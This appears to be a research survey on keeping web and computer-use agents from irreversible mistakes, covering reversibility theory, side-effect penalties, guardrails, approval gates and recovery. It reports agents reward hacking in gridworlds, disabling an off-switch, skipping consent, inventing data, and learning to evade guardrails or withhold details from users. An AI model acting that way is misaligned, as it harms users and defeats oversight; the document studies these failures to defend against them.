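Irreversible actions make a judge's mistakes more harmful and harder to learn from. Scoring a payment after it is made can't bring the money back, and an agent can't safely test whether a payment is wrong by making it. Training usually hides these problems because practice environments reset after every run. A judge that is accurate enough to improve an agent may therefore still be too inaccurate to authorise a payment. Researchers have proposed penalties for side effects, but the best-known ones were designed for very small simulated worlds and are hard to apply to websites.

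### When can an agent undo an action?

Research on automated planning defines reversibility precisely. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) considers actions with several possible outcomes, such as an order that the shop may or may not have shipped. An action is *weakly reversible* if, after every outcome, some sequence of further actions could lead back to the original state, though this may take luck. It is *strongly reversible* if some recovery plan always gets back to that state eventually, assuming that any outcome that stays possible occurs sooner or later.

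An action is weakly or strongly reversible within a budget *k* if recovery costs at most *k* after every outcome. The recovery cost is that of the lowest-cost successful route back for weak reversibility, and that of the highest-cost route the plan might take for strong reversibility.

In one example, every action a shopping agent takes has a cost of 1, except returning an item, which has a cost of 10. Adding an item to the cart is always reversible within a budget of 1. To reverse an order that has shipped, the agent has to return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart, at a cost of at least 12. The item may also sell out while the agent is adding it, forcing another search. The agent eventually gets back to where it was before the order, but the total cost has no upper limit.

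The same distinctions apply to common actions of web and computer-use agents.

| Action | Can the agent undo it? | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Yes, by deleting the draft | One step |
| Sending a message | Only if the service allows a recall before anyone reads it | One step, or no route back |
| Paying for a room | For certain at a refundable rate; otherwise only if the hotel agrees | A fee, or up to the full price |
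| Deleting a file | For certain from the recycle bin; after that, only if a backup exists | One step, or a long recovery |

A click on "Delete" can be harmless or permanent depending on a setting that may not appear on the screen. The planning definitions assume that the planner sees the whole state and knows every possible outcome, but a web agent does neither.

Even with full information, a guaranteed, limited-cost recovery is much rarer than a possible one. Canonaco and colleagues examined 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found a possible route back for 900, but a guaranteed route with a limited cost for only 383. They proved 158 irreversible and couldn't classify the other 813. Their search considered only some of the possible recovery plans, so it may have missed a few that met the cost limit.

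Labels on tools could give an agent some of the missing information. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) discusses reversibility classes for agents' actions, which a safeguard could use to decide when to stop. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, already lets a provider mark a tool as destructive. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these marks are only advisory, and cites a census of 98,291 tools that found them too coarse to show what a particular call does.

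### A score that comes too late

If the hotel agent pays for the wrong nights, an outcome score of zero makes the next agent less likely to repeat the mistake, but the user still has the wrong booking. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the intrusion ended.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct whatever went wrong. This works only if the agent's mistakes leave the right goal achievable. If a faulty reward leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment, fixing the reward afterwards does not undo the damage.

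Even a more thorough judge can penalise an unsafe action only after the agent has taken it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a judge that reads the whole run, so it can penalise an unsafe action along the way even when the final answer looks acceptable. This should make the agent safer later, but GRPO learns directly only from actions that the agent has sampled. To learn from outcomes not to pay for a booking on the wrong nights, the agent has to pay for one at least once, and on a live site it spends real money.

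### Trial and error needs a way back

Theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning often depend on the agent being able to recover. They limit the agent's *regret*, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the learning agent did earn:

regret = T × ρ* − reward collected in T steps

Here ρ* is the best achievable average reward per step. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how well connected an environment is by its *diameter* D. For any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. Their algorithm's regret is at most about

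D × S × √(A × T)

for S states and A actions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the agent practises for 100 times as long, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on its average loss per step falls to a tenth. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid regret of about √(D × S × A × T) in the worst case, so environments that are harder to get around are unavoidably harder to learn.

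If an action permanently closes off a state, the diameter D is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Jaksch and colleagues note that when the diameter is finite, the best average reward doesn't depend on where the agent starts. After an agent permanently closes a user's account, the best average reward it can reach may be lower than before.

Suppose a website has two unlabelled buttons. One starts a service that earns the user 1 euro a day, the other closes the account forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it presses one at once, it has an even chance of losing a euro a day from then on, so its expected regret after T days is T/2. If it presses neither, its regret is T. No learning algorithm can do better than T/2 here, because the agent can't recover from pressing the wrong button.

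Language models are trained on a lot of text about websites, so they can usually predict what a "Delete account" button does without pressing it. They can still fail to predict an action's consequences when the page doesn't state them, as with a button that submits an order without a final confirmation.

### Practice environments forget the damage

Developers avoid much of this difficulty by training in environments they can reset. The mock services in *Qwen-CUA*, for example, return to a known state, so an agent can make a disastrous payment and try again. The agent won't have this reset when it works for a real user.

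Resetting the environment between runs also means that an agent loses nothing by destroying data unless the reward penalises it. Suppose an agent has to save a report on a full disk. It can move some files elsewhere, which takes many steps, or permanently delete the user's photos, which takes one. The checking program looks only for the report, and gives a reward of 1 if it was saved and 0 if it wasn't. If moving the files succeeds within the step limit in 70% of runs and deleting the photos succeeds in 90%, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.9. Training then favours deletion, and the loss never affects later runs because the photos are restored before each one.

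The checking program evaluates the report correctly in this example. To discourage the deletion, it would also have to compare the rest of the disk with its starting state, and someone would have to decide which changes the user would mind.

### Choosing without trying

Search also depends on being able to undo actions. If an agent has three ways to complete a task, each with an independent 50% chance of working, and can undo each failure before trying the next, it succeeds 87.5% of the time. If its first attempt is final, it succeeds only 50% of the time unless it can tell in advance which way is best.

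This is why Kim and colleagues score actions before the agent takes them. An agent booking a hotel can still freely compare options and correct the dates until it reaches the payment page. However, the judge must score the final click before its result is known. A second model can predict the next page, as in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, but if it wrongly predicts free cancellation, the agent discovers the error only after paying.

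### How sure should an agent be before it acts?

Suppose a correct action gains the user G compared with not acting, and a wrong one loses L. If the action is right with probability *p*, acting is worthwhile on average when pG exceeds (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (L + G)

If a mistake would do as much harm as success would do good, the agent should act when it is more than 50% sure of success. If the harm would be 50 times as large as the good, it should be more than 98% sure before acting.

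When the agent can fully undo a mistake, L is only the cost of undoing it. In the shopping example, suppose a correct action is worth 4 units. If removing a wrong item from the cart costs 1 unit, adding an item is worthwhile when the agent's confidence is above 20%. If reversing a mistaken purchase costs 12 units, the agent needs at least 75% confidence to place an order.

A judge changes these odds by filtering the agent's proposals. Suppose 70% of the proposed steps are right, and the judge approves 70% of the right steps and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 49% of all proposals are right and approved, and 1.5% are wrong and approved, so an approved step is right 97% of the time. The table compares this agent with a better one, and with one that has learned to propose wrong steps that the judge approves 90% of the time.

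| Agent | Approved steps that are right | Average result per approved step if L = G | Average result if L = 50G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of proposals right, ordinary mistakes | 97% | +0.94G | −0.51G |
| 90% of proposals right, ordinary mistakes | 99.2% | +0.98G | +0.60G |
| 70% of proposals right, mistakes that fool the judge | 64% | +0.29G | −17.1G |

When a wrong step does as much harm as a right step does good, even the agent that exploits the judge is worth using. When a wrong step does 50 times as much harm, the judge is slightly too weak, so the ordinary agent makes a small loss on average and the agent that exploits the judge makes a very large one. To make the ordinary agent safe enough, the judge would have to approve fewer than about 3.3% of wrong steps while still approving 70% of right ones.

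This judge has a J, the measure from Rad and colleagues, of 0.65, which would be good enough for training if its errors were random. Authorising payments requires a stricter standard. If a task needs five such approvals and the errors are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one approved step is wrong.

The usual reward of 0 or 1 also trains an agent to act on the wrong threshold. A wrong payment scores the same as no payment, which amounts to setting L to zero. The agent then maximizes its reward by paying whenever there is any chance that the payment is right.

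A heavy penalty for wrong payments can fail when the judge is too strict. Suppose the reward is 1 for an approved payment, −50 for a rejected one and 0 for not paying. The judge above approves 70% of correct payments, so a correct payment earns an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 50 = −14.3, and the agent would learn never to pay. The judge would have to approve more than 98% of correct payments to make them worth making, a much higher share than the Universal Verifier achieved on finished runs.

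### Penalising side effects

Another approach is to penalise disruption in general, so that designers don't have to list every bad consequence. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

*d* measures how far the actual state *s* deviates from a baseline state *s′*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An agent crossing a room should go around a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time, but an agent making an omelette should still break the eggs, because the task reward outweighs the penalty.

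A badly chosen baseline creates new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one test, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt put it back after collecting the reward. A booking agent with the same incentive would reserve a room, collect its reward and then cancel the reservation.

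Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, a baseline that Turner and colleagues introduced. This baseline removed both problems in their tests. Because some damage appears later, they also simulate what would happen if the agent then stopped acting.

Their measure of deviation, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

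d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum covers all N states *x*, and R(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach *x* and 0 if it can't.

An agent might have access to a folder of three files that it can delete but not restore. Each file is either present or gone, so the folder has eight possible states, all reachable at the start. After one deletion, only four remain reachable, and relative reachability gives a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5. After three deletions, only the empty folder remains reachable, and the total penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the folder, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after deleting one file the agent has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability is better, but it still adds a smaller penalty for each further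 file deleted. It also treats all files as equally important, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for different states from people.

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method in Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with other goals the agent might have had. Its reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after action *a*, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The goals can be random. An action that destroys options usually affects many goals at once, so protecting unrelated goals tends to protect the one the designers really meant. In small grid puzzles, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

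The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on improves its prospects for almost every goal. However, an agent using the formula without a model of the environment still disabled its off-switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and so missed most of the delayed effect.

### Why these penalties don't transfer easily to the web

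Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that doing nothing is not always a safe baseline for measuring side effects. A car that stops steering on a motorway will crash. A web agent that cancels an old hotel reservation and stops before booking the new one leaves the user without a room.

An agent should sometimes undo its own actions. For example, if it opens the front door to go shopping, it should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt, but it also removes the incentive to close the door. Lindner and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. They add that when every action changes the environment a great deal, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting and a weak one fails to prevent real damage.

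For payments, the more basic problem is that impact can be neutral or good as well as bad. Paying 280 euros for the right nights reduces the user's future options about as much as paying 280 euros for the wrong ones. An impact penalty might stop an agent from deleting unrelated files, but it would penalize both bookings about equally, so it has to work alongside an accurate judge of which one the user wanted.

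Computation is another obstacle. Krakovna and colleagues' exact method compares all pairs of states, which they say is intractable beyond small grids. A web agent also can't list the states of a booking site or simulate doing nothing on it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended attainable utility preservation to larger simulated worlds, where preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

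*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language models by replacing the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models. The method becomes more cautious after each observed harm and less cautious after safe actions, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. A target of 1% would still allow about ten wrong payments in a thousand, and the method adjusts only after observing harm.

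### Language agents in the old test worlds

The 2017 suite AI Safety Gridworlds includes a puzzle about irreversible side effects, in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. Pushing the box down into a corner opens the shortest path but leaves it stuck. Pushing it sideways takes slightly longer but keeps it movable. The agent sees a reward for reaching the goal quickly, but not a hidden score that also subtracts points if the box is stuck.

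In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the suite to text and tested four language models on it without task-specific training. On the box puzzle, the hidden scores averaged 6.4 to 9.5 points below the visible ones. A closely related version of the puzzle deducts 10 points for a cornered box, so the models probably did lasting damage in most attempts. The prompts didn't explain the goal or what counted as safe, so some of the damage may have been due to ignorance.

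Çağatan and Zhao then trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO on four other puzzles from the suite. In a boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one rewarded tile. Their visible reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0. Scoring steps separately didn't fix a similar failure in another puzzle, because the agents never tried the safe route, so training had no good example to reinforce.

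An island puzzle shows how training with resets can reward a disastrous action. Entering the water ends the attempt, while each step on land loses a point. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, since failing quickly lost fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook the water for the goal, and training then reinforced the mistake. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach the real goal, but others didn't.

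*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their behaviour on the box puzzle with experience. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each model rewrote its own instructions after every three attempts. When told only their visible reward, both models typically settled on the shortcut, which had a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35. One set of instructions written by a model told the agent never to move away from the goal's direction, which ruled out the safe detour.

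When the agent also received a warning after each dangerous step, it typically found the detour within a round or two and scored 43 on both measures. It gave up only 2 visible points to avoid a hidden loss of 10. However, the warnings came from a program with access to the hidden score. When false warnings followed 10% or more of the safe steps, Claude's hidden score fell back to 35. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, which may be worse because the agent gets no sign of the danger. The agent also had to push the box into the corner before it could receive the warning, which is acceptable only in an environment that resets.

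### How often do web agents overstep?

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) measured whether web agents finish tasks without breaking rules. Its 375 tasks use a software development site, an online shop's administration pages and a customer database. The tasks have 3,057 rules in total, such as asking the user before deleting a customer record, staying out of certain pages and never inventing data.

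The three agents tested completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved at least one violation. The rate of completion without violations fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. Failures to ask for consent, invented data and other departures from the instructions together made up 70% of the violations.

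The best agent at completing tasks also skipped consent most often, with 37 breaches compared with 4 for the next best. A low number of violations can be a sign of incompetence. The weakest agent had a small gap between completion and rule-abiding completion, which Levy and colleagues attribute to its seldom getting far enough for the rules to matter.

These results don't measure how often agents cause irreversible harm. Many of the rules concern harmless mistakes, and the simulated user approves every request, so the benchmark tests whether an agent asks for approval but not whether it accepts a refusal. All three agents used GPT-4o, which is now old. *SecondChance* (2026), a newer benchmark, is devoted to recovery after a mistake, which is a separate ability.

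The completion figures also count a task as done if any of three attempts succeeded. All three attempts succeeded within the rules on only 2% to 5% of tasks, depending on the agent. A user whose agent makes a non-refundable payment gets one attempt, so the relevant success rate is between that 2% to 5% and the 10% to 20% that the agents reached with three tries.

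## How can agents be kept from irreversible mistakes when the reward is imperfect?

Developers can check an action before the agent takes it, have the agent stop for the user's approval, penalise destructive actions in training, halt a run that is going wrong, or repair the damage afterwards. Tests support each of these to some extent, but none has proved reliable enough to protect a payment on its own. Fixed rules about what an action does are harder to fool than learned checks, but they miss whatever developers didn't foresee. Learned checks cover more cases, and they stay informative for longer if developers don't also train the agent to satisfy them.

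### Predicting how risky an action is

A *guardrail* assesses each proposed action and can pause the agent before it acts. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues collected 4,939 actions on 193 real websites to train and test guardrails. Human annotators gave each action one of three risk levels.

| Level | Consequences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Trivial, and the user can undo them at once | Following a link, typing a review without submitting it |
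| Low | Minor and reversible, and they affect only the user | Adding an item to a cart, logging out |
| High | Significant or irreversible, possibly affecting others or carrying legal, financial or ethical risk | Sending an email, posting a review, deleting an account |

The annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't settle its level any other way, so some labels are themselves predictions.

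The most important measure is recall, the share of high-risk actions that the guardrail recognises. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% intolerable for financial transactions, because one risky action in twenty would get through. The models they tested scored far below that. On social and entertainment sites, o3 recognised 32% or 39% of high-risk actions, depending on whether it received the page as text or as a screenshot. Newer models may do better.

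Training helped a lot, but less on unfamiliar kinds of site. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset recognised 90% of high-risk actions on new websites from categories it had seen in training, but 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the training data left out.

With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified more actions correctly overall when used as a guardrail, but it recognised fewer high-risk ones in six of eight comparisons. The guardrail models also relied too much on the wording of buttons, and tended to rate "Checkout" as high-risk even where it only opened the next page.

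A WebGuard model receives the page and the proposed action but not the agent's reasons for it, so the agent can't win approval with a persuasive explanation, as it might with WebArbiter. But if training penalised the agent for every warning, it could still learn to choose the risky actions that the guardrail misses.

### Predicting the next page

Many of these errors happen because the agent doesn't know what a button will do. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a *world model*, which predicts how an action will change a website. WebDreamer (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as its world model to plan web tasks. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, predicted pages also made the judge more accurate at choosing useful actions, but the experiment didn't measure how well it recognised dangerous ones.

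A guardrail that uses a world model relies on the predicted page, and a wrong prediction may become apparent only after the agent has paid. An agent rewarded based on predicted pages could also learn to favour actions whose results the world model predicts too optimistically.

### Rules about what an action can undo

Fixed rules avoid some of this guesswork. *Can You Undo It?* sorts calls to software tools into five classes.

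| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | A saved copy that the agent can write back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
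| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without approval |

A program assigns the class by looking up the tool and its arguments, and treats any unknown tool as R4. By default, the gate requests approval for R2 and above. No language model is involved in the lookup, so an agent can't persuade the program to assign a lower class. The agent could still look for a misclassified tool, or achieve the same effect with a tool that the rules treat as harmless.

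The classes are drafts. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreed with 51%, and usually chose a higher class for the rest. The approach also suits named tools better than websites, because an agent that works through the screen may use the same "click" tool to view a photo and to pay for a room.

In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for clicks. Their agent explores several routes through a website and returns to an earlier page when another route looks better. This works only while the earlier pages are still valid, so the agent has to detect when it has changed something permanently.

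Before an action, WebOperator treats most button clicks and presses of the Enter key as potentially destructive. It exempts links and buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". After the action, it checks the browser's network traffic and treats requests that only fetch data as safe. If it finds a request of a type that usually changes data on the server, it classifies the action as destructive, discards all earlier pages from its search, and continues from the current one.

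Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance were destructive by this second test. The test is also approximate, since a website can run a harmless search using a type of request normally used to change data. It also comes too late to prevent the damage.

WebOperator also postpones destructive actions while it explores safer ones. On 155 WebArena tasks, adding only the ability to go back lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%. Also handling destructive actions and saving return points didn't change the rate. A better rule for choosing actions, which included the postponement, raised it to 58.7%, and testing each return in a separate browser tab raised it to 60.0%. Each rise or drop amounts to between 2 and 11 tasks, and the success rate doesn't measure unwanted changes.

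WebOperator's rules limit when the agent can take a destructive action, but they do not ensure that it picks the right one. When it must choose between several destructive actions, it keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, so an error in that model can lead the agent to take the wrong irreversible action.

### Stopping for the user

Users often have information that guardrails lack, such as which nights they meant to book. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) trained Microsoft's small web agent to stop at *critical points*. These are binding steps that need the user's permission because they use personal information, communicate on the user's behalf or are hard to reverse. For example, an agent asked to book a flight should find the right one and stop before buying it.

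Fara-7B learned to stop at critical points by imitating runs by a team of larger agents. A supervising agent checked for a critical point at every step, and its decision to stop overrode all others. When it decided to stop, the software disabled every other action rather than ending the run automatically, so that the working agent would write down why it had to stop. Awadallah and colleagues wanted Fara-7B to learn those reasons and apply them to new situations.

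Awadallah and colleagues tested Fara-7B on 23 tasks in replicas of popular websites, and it stopped in time in 19. In two of the other four tasks, it only marked an email as read. In another, it liked a post, as the user had asked, and in the last, it published a post without confirmation. With so few tasks, the true rate of stopping in time could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 95%. Awadallah and colleagues also warn that Fara-7B may behave unexpectedly beyond a critical point, because its training data contains no examples of what to do there.

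Its successor stops in a narrower set of cases. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask when information is missing, when the task is ambiguous, or when an irreversible action lacks the user's authorisation. This should mean fewer interruptions, but it could miss the central error in the hotel task, which is entering the wrong nights. The user has already authorised a payment of up to 300 euros, so an agent that hasn't noticed the error has no reason to ask.

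### The cost of asking too often

Users who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without reading. Yash Lara, one of Fara-7B's developers, told VentureBeat that a good interface should let users step in when necessary while avoiding "approval fatigue".

*Can You Undo It?* applies different rules to recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate how often each rule would interrupt the agent. The recordings include 1,209 ordinary runs and others in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The table also shows how many of 29 harmful actions from successful attacks each rule would have paused.

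| When the gate requests approval | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions paused | Successful ordinary runs with no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 | 312 of 770 |
| For every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 | 118 of 770 |
| By reversibility class, with tracking of what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 | 119 of 770 |

The reversibility gate would have interrupted about 85% of the successful ordinary runs at least once. It paused more attacks than the simple rule for changes because it treated opening a web page as a possible way to leak data. Without that assumption, it paused 18, the same number as the simple rule. The 29 actions exclude 18 other successful attacks that the researchers couldn't trace to a particular action. Because the attacks were deliberate, the attack figures don't measure how well the gate would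 catch an agent's own mistakes.

The value of asking depends on how closely the user reads. Let *p* be the probability that the action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *k* the share of mistakes that the user would notice, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × k × L > c

Suppose the agent is 97% sure that a 280-euro booking is correct. If the user would notice 90% of mistakes, asking for confirmation saves 0.03 × 0.9 × 280, or about 7.60 euros on average. If the user has got used to clicking "approve" and would notice only 10%, it saves about 0.80 euros. Needless requests to confirm drafts and shopping carts can therefore make the request to confirm the payment less useful.

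Reinforcement learning could make agents less likely to ask for approval. If a judge rewards only completed bookings and no simulated user replies to requests, an agent that stops to ask earns zero reward, so training favours agents that pay without asking. Adding a simulated user who approves everything would fix that, but training would not reward the agent for making its requests informative. If the simulated user sometimes refuses, the agent might learn to leave out details that lead to refusals, such as the dates. A confirmation screen that takes the dates and price directly from the website would make this harder.

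### Penalising destructive actions in training

The guardrails above don't change the agent's own tendencies. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) aims to change them by adding a penalty to the usual outcome reward. A fixed rule, based on the agent's situation and action, penalises specific mistakes such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. Training applies the penalty only to the tokens of the offending action, and normalises penalties separately from outcome rewards so that neither dominates the other.

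The penalty can teach the agent something even when every run in a group fails and GRPO has no differences in outcome reward to learn from. If one of the failed runs also deletes the user's files, training discourages the deletion.

Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and repeated each experiment five times.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
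|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per run | About 4 | About 13 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The difference in task success is within the variation between repetitions. The agent became much less destructive without becoming passive, but it still took about two destructive actions in every three runs. It also completed very few tasks. A more capable agent would more often find destructive shortcuts that lead to success, and the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would still work for such an agent.

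A penalty alone doesn't work, because the safest policy is to do nothing. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every repetition. They also advise against penalising a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid that penalty by stopping early.

The size of the penalty matters too. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that if rewards have no upper limit, a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty. In the earlier example of the full disk, deleting the user's photos earned 0.2 more on average than moving files, so deletion would still score higher with a penalty below 0.2. The paper proposes estimating rule violations and rewards separately. The agent first narrows its choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of those. A higher reward then can't make up for more expected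 violations, but a rule that wrongly forbids every payment would also prevent every booking.

*Risk-Gated Hierarchical Option Policies for Budgeted Web Navigation with Irreversible-Action Failure* (2026) proposes penalizing web operations in the training objective and blocking those with a high predicted chance of irreversible failure, but it gives no numbers for its results.

Unlike outcome judges, fixed rules need only the current state and the proposed action, so training software could use them to block a deletion before it happens and penalise the agent for attempting it. The agent would then learn from the attempt without doing the damage.

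### When good behaviour earns a bonus

Li and Shi also give the agent a small bonus when it does what a rule requires, such as checking a condition before acting. They found that learning was slower and less stable without the bonus. But an agent may collect such bonuses without doing the task. In a software repair test, an 8-billion-parameter model received bonuses for running tests and editing code. By the end of training, it ran tests about 8 times per run in one repetition and 13 times in the other, yet it fixed almost no bugs. Li and Shi describe this as more disciplined work, and some of it may be, but the model may also have been acting just to collect the bonuses.

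The fixed rules in *Lean4AgenticRL* avoid this problem because they only subtract reward. They penalise repeated commands and commands that only wait or print fixed text.

An agent also can't learn from a bonus for an action it never tries. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to request access before changing a protected file. If it didn't, the system reported success but changed nothing. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely, while one demonstration was enough for the agent to learn the task. An agent that never asks before paying may likewise need examples of asking, which is how Fara-7B learned to stop.

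Li and Shi warn against replacing fixed rules with a learned judge of good behaviour, because the agent can learn to fool the judge. Rules also have loopholes. If a rule forbids deleting a folder but not overwriting the files in it, training can make overwriting more common.

### Keeping one check out of the reward

Developers may want to turn a guardrail's warnings into penalties. This can reduce harmful behaviour and also make the guardrail less useful.

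Penalising guardrail warnings in training can increase harm. Suppose an agent attempts 30 unauthorised high-risk actions in 1,000 tasks, and a guardrail blocks 20 of them, issuing a warning each time. The other 10 get through. The developers then penalise every warning in training. The agent gives up 10 of the blocked actions and replaces the other 10 with kinds that the guardrail misses. It still attempts the 10 that got through before, so 20 now get through without a warning, twice as many as before.

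Leaving the warnings out of the reward formula isn't enough to keep an agent from learning to evade the guardrail. If the guardrail blocks actions during training and the blocked runs fail, the agent still gets more reward by avoiding detection. Developers can also weaken a guardrail indirectly by training many agents and keeping the one that triggers the fewest warnings.

A safer arrangement uses fixed rules for penalties in training and keeps a separate guardrail for testing and real use. The rules and the guardrail should make different mistakes, which is unlikely if the same model supplied the labels for both. OpenAI's plan to add reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour would benefit from this separation, because its monitors could otherwise miss the same unsafe behaviour as the reward models.

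### Stopping a run that is going wrong

Some failures become clear only over several steps. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn a judge's step-by-step scores into a decision about when to stop a run. After each step *t*, their method estimates the ratio

Mₜ = (probability of these scores in a run that will fail) / (probability of these scores in a run that will succeed)

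If the scores so far are five times as common in failing runs as in successful ones, the ratio is 5. The method stops the run if the ratio exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it records the highest ratio reached in each of a set of earlier runs known to have succeeded. It then chooses a value that only a small share of successful runs would exceed, with a margin to account for the limited number of earlier runs.

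This guarantees a limit on *false alarms*, the share of successful runs that the method stops, but not on how many failures it misses. On HotpotQA questions, with the limit at 40%, the method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Applying the same limit directly to the judge's scores stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones.

For payments, missed failures matter more. Sadhuka and colleagues note that developers can reverse the test to limit missed failures instead. The agent could then hold a payment until the test had cleared the run. But under the paper's formula and its way of dividing the permitted error, setting the threshold takes at least 116 failed runs for a 5% limit and at least 765 for a 1% limit.

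The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the earlier ones. Training changes the agent's behaviour, so developers would have to collect new runs and reset the threshold after each round. If an agent learned to make its failures score like successes, the ratio would no longer distinguish them.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and question answering, where a late alarm wastes only computing time. A web agent may already have made a payment when the alarm goes off. It can also do damage while completing its task successfully, so the earlier runs would need labels for harm as well as success. A check like the Universal Verifier's search for side effects could supply some of these labels, though some would be wrong.

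### Restoring what the agent changed

A saved copy may help if the agent has already done damage. The gate in *Can You Undo It?* lets a developer treat some changes to private files as restorable, but only if the software first confirms that it has saved a copy. If saving fails, the action returns to its original class.

Restoring a saved copy can cause new damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file removed the agent's mistake but also erased the person's work. Another method compared the file before the agent's edit, after it, and after the person's edit, and removed only the agent's change. When both edits affected the same line, this method left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

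Saved copies can also undo changes only to things the user controls. Restoring a laptop doesn't cancel a hotel booking or unsend an email. In the recorded runs, saving copies removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in ordinary use, because few actions met the conditions.

### Choosing how to repair the harm

When restoring a saved copy can't fix the problem, the agent may still be able to limit the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents should do this. In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' private data in a public company chat instead of the accounting team's channel. To recover well, the agent should delete the message, check who still has access, send the file to the right channel and explain the mistake. These steps can't protect data that someone has already copied.

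The researchers collected 1,130 human comparisons of written recovery plans. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. The researchers trained a small reward model on these comparisons and used it to choose among ten plans that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed for each problem.

The researchers tested this on BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on Linux desktops. Human reviewers compared complete recovery attempts in pairs. From these comparisons, the researchers estimate that people would prefer attempts in which the reward model chose the plan to attempts by Claude alone 67% of the time. The estimate was 61% when another model chose the plan using written criteria.

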